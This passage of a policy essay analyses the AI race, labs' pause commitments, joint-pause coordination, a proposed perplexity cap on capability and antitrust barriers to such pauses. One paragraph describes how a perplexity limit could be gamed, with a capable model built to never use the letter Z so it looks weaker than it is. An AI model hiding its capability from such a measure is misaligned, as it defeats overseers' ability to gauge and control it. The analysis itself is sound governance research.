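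Nobody has measured how much risk racing adds. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway, which suggests that one company's restraint did not delay it for long. Anthropic's supporters can also argue that a careful competitor makes others more careful, in which case *r* could be negative. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied safeguards to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google published similar ones within eight months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of such policies.

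Anthropic's later plans suggest the opposite. Mowshowitz interprets its share sale filing to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes this will find it hard to avoid pushing its competitors to move faster.

The four decisions above also suggest that the replacement argument is stronger for some companies than for others. Google and Anthropic could not deny the Pentagon a service that their competitors could provide. Anthropic's restraint with Mythos did more, because its competitors probably could not match Mythos for months. Restraint therefore achieves the most when a company is far ahead, which is also when it has the most sales to lose.

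### Who estimates the risk

A company that uses this argument is estimating whether its own existence is good for the world. If the answer is no, its founders should give up a business that may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and its staff should leave well-paid jobs. In the example, lowering *r* from 0.6 to 0.4 points turns a reason to close into a reason to grow. No experiment could distinguish those two figures, so the people making the estimate can easily settle, in good faith, on the one that lets them continue.

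AI companies can also be wrong to believe they are more careful than their rivals. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that if every company believes this, each will conclude that it should keep going. Two companies might both put their own risk at 2% and the other's at 3%, but they cannot both be right. If both are really at 3%, the second company to enter has added the risk from racing without making anything safer.

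The argument may still be correct, since a company with a financial interest in an estimate can
 estimate accurately. But outsiders have good reason to want an independent estimate and to ask the company in advance what evidence would persuade it to stop. Amodei seems to accept part of this criticism. According to Quartz, his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that the prize is too large for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it down.

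### Whether staying out has victims

Defenders of the argument can reply that refusing to take part is not always the safer choice. If racing adds only 0.1 percentage points, the risk is 2.6% with the careful company and 3% without it. For a catastrophe that killed 100 million people, staying out would lead to 400,000 more deaths on average. The founders would have avoided taking part, but that would not help the people who died. Patients who might have benefited from the company's medical research would also lose out, and they are as real as the victims of an accident.

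In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known reason to hesitate. A chemist called George needs work and is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it. Williams thought that a theory under which George should simply accept would leave out his special responsibility for his own actions, as opposed to other people's.

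People who stress the duty not to harm can object that the careful company, by leading, creates a 2% danger that it would not have created by staying out, and that a worse rival does not by itself entitle it to endanger strangers. Yet most people accept that firefighters may do some damage themselves, burning a strip of land to stop a larger fire. But firefighters answer to a public authority and don't earn more by burning a wider strip. The replacement argument would be easier to accept from a company that also answered to a public authority and didn't earn more by creating more danger.

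The argument is also weaker when it is used to decide what a company should do next, rather than whether it should exist. Even if the world is safer with a careful company in the race, that doesn't mean the company must release each product as fast as its rivals do. Entering helps only because the company takes fewer risks when it leads. If it drops every precaution that slows it down, its risk rises from 2% towards 3% and the reason for entering disappears.

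### Promises to stop alone

OpenAI's 2018 Charter dealt with racing more directly than any company's policy has since. The Charter said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. In that case, OpenAI's help would remove the risk from racing, provided the leading project was careful.

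But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and safe enough. If it trusted its own methods more than anyone else's, the promise might never apply. Keeping the promise would also mean asking thousands of employees and investors to accept that a competitor had won. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise and explain how it has prepared to keep it. Altman's 2026 principles replace it with a much looser expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further.

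Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which others followed, originally committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever competitors did. The main exception was an emergency in which, for example, a rogue state was developing AI recklessly. In 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally and separated what it would do itself from what it thought the industry should do. It would still delay a model if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

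Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder who oversaw the policy, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The example partly supports him, because the risk returns to 3% if the careful company drops out. A promise to stop could therefore make people less safe. The new conditions also fit the evidence that restraint works best for a company that is ahead. But Anthropic would judge for itself whether it was ahead, and in a close race it might never be sure. Mowshowitz concludes from the share sale filing that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

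OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a similar exception, under which the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but if every company has such a clause, one careless release could loosen standards across the industry.

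California law may unintentionally encourage AI companies to promise less. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published policy, so a strict policy carries more legal risk than a vague one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to stop development when a model reaches a critical level of danger without adequate safeguards. Not For Private Gain found no such commitment in OpenAI's newer policy, which is the one California can enforce.

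### What a joint pause would need

A company that won't stop on its own can still offer to stop if its rivals do. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In September Pachocki wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution" and that he expected companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

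Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other although both would gain from cooperating. Whether the comparison is right depends on how the companies judge their decisions. Suppose two companies are considering a six-month pause. If both pause, each loses $20 billion, and everyone else avoids $500 billion of expected harm. If only one pauses, it loses $100 billion, the other gains $50 billion, and the expected harm to everyone else is not reduced.

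A company that judges by profit will continue whatever the other does. If the other pauses, it earns $50 billion by continuing and loses $20 billion by pausing. If the other continues, it avoids a $100 billion loss by continuing too. A company that judges by the effect on everyone will pause if the other does, because a joint pause does $460 billion of net good, which would be lost if it continued. But it won't pause alone, because that costs the two companies a combined $50 billion and protects nobody.

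Two companies that put humanity first need only a reliable way to check on each other, whereas profit-minded ones also need a penalty for cheating. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". A company that puts humanity first would say this, but a profit-minded one could safely say it too if it expected that nobody would ever be able to verify a pause.

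According to Felstead, Anthropic thinks a real pause would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and confirm that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei doubted that a pause by companies in democracies would hold back authoritarian countries, though he has since called for the industry to slow down together.

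Outside inspectors could do some of the checking. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, the research organisation that studied the July incident, access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic would expect these figures to change if companies coordinated a slowdown. Inspectors at two companies could show each that the other was not cheating, but they could not detect a secret training run at a third.

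### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

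Altman and Brockman favoured a measure called perplexity, which Pachocki had suggested about a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. It describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. If the model gives the correct next words in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, then

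perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. More capable models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would forbid training models with a perplexity below an agreed value.

OpenAI published its own scores, which gave competitors useful information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's view that the urgency of shared standards outweighed this concern. Four days after Altman and Brockman's proposal, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures on the same measure and offered to work on shared ones. Kaplan called the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses abilities that models gain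 after pretraining, companies could game it, and it would encourage them to rely more on RL, which has its own safety problems.

The measure can miss large gains in capability. Two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same score after pretraining, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability, and that much of the gain came from RL. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that models anyone can download still improved at fixed perplexity, about half as fast as the best ones did. If that also holds for the leading companies, a year under such a limit would bring roughly six months of ordinary progress.

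In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on perplexity would be good but weaker than other proposals. To show how a company could cheat, they imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so seem less capable than it was. Pachocki had acknowledged other difficulties, including that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare and that a score does not identify any particular danger.

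A limit that halved the speed of progress would still give safety researchers more time, so these objections are better reasons to add other measures than to reject the limit. The companies negotiating it also have commercial interests in its design. A company that is better at RL than its rivals would lose less from a limit on pretraining, and a company that leads in pretraining might want the limit somewhere else. Smaller competitors may suspect that the leaders want to keep them out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes this complaint about the safety laws Amodei supports, comparing them to an approval process designed by drug companies that is too expensive for makers of generic drugs.

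### Why competitors may not be free to agree

That suspicion is also the reason for antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. A joint pause for safety is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products, so from outside it can look very similar to a cartel. Kahan and Rock's example of five companies that all become more valuable by producing less shows why judges are suspicious of such agreements.

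Felstead doubts that a court would accept safety as a defence, even if it agreed to weigh the benefits. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that price competition would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." An AI company could answer that its case is different because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from it. But it might have to spend years in court to find out whether that answer would succeed, and it would owe three times the damages if it lost.

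The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge in court, but there is also little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal contract is much riskier. If each company separately hires the same auditor, the risk is somewhere in between. Commitments, notification, inspections and penalties would make a pause work, but they would also help prove that the companies had an unlawful agreement.

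Pachocki's version, in which each company adopts common limits for itself, may be safer for this reason, although a court might still infer an agreement if rivals negotiated the limits together. OpenAI has promised to develop voluntary standards with other leading companies "with or without government support". Government support would help a great deal, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce the antitrust laws, could say publicly which safety agreements they would tolerate, though state attorneys general and private parties could still sue. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified levels of danger, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law would also bind a competitor that refused to join a voluntary pause.
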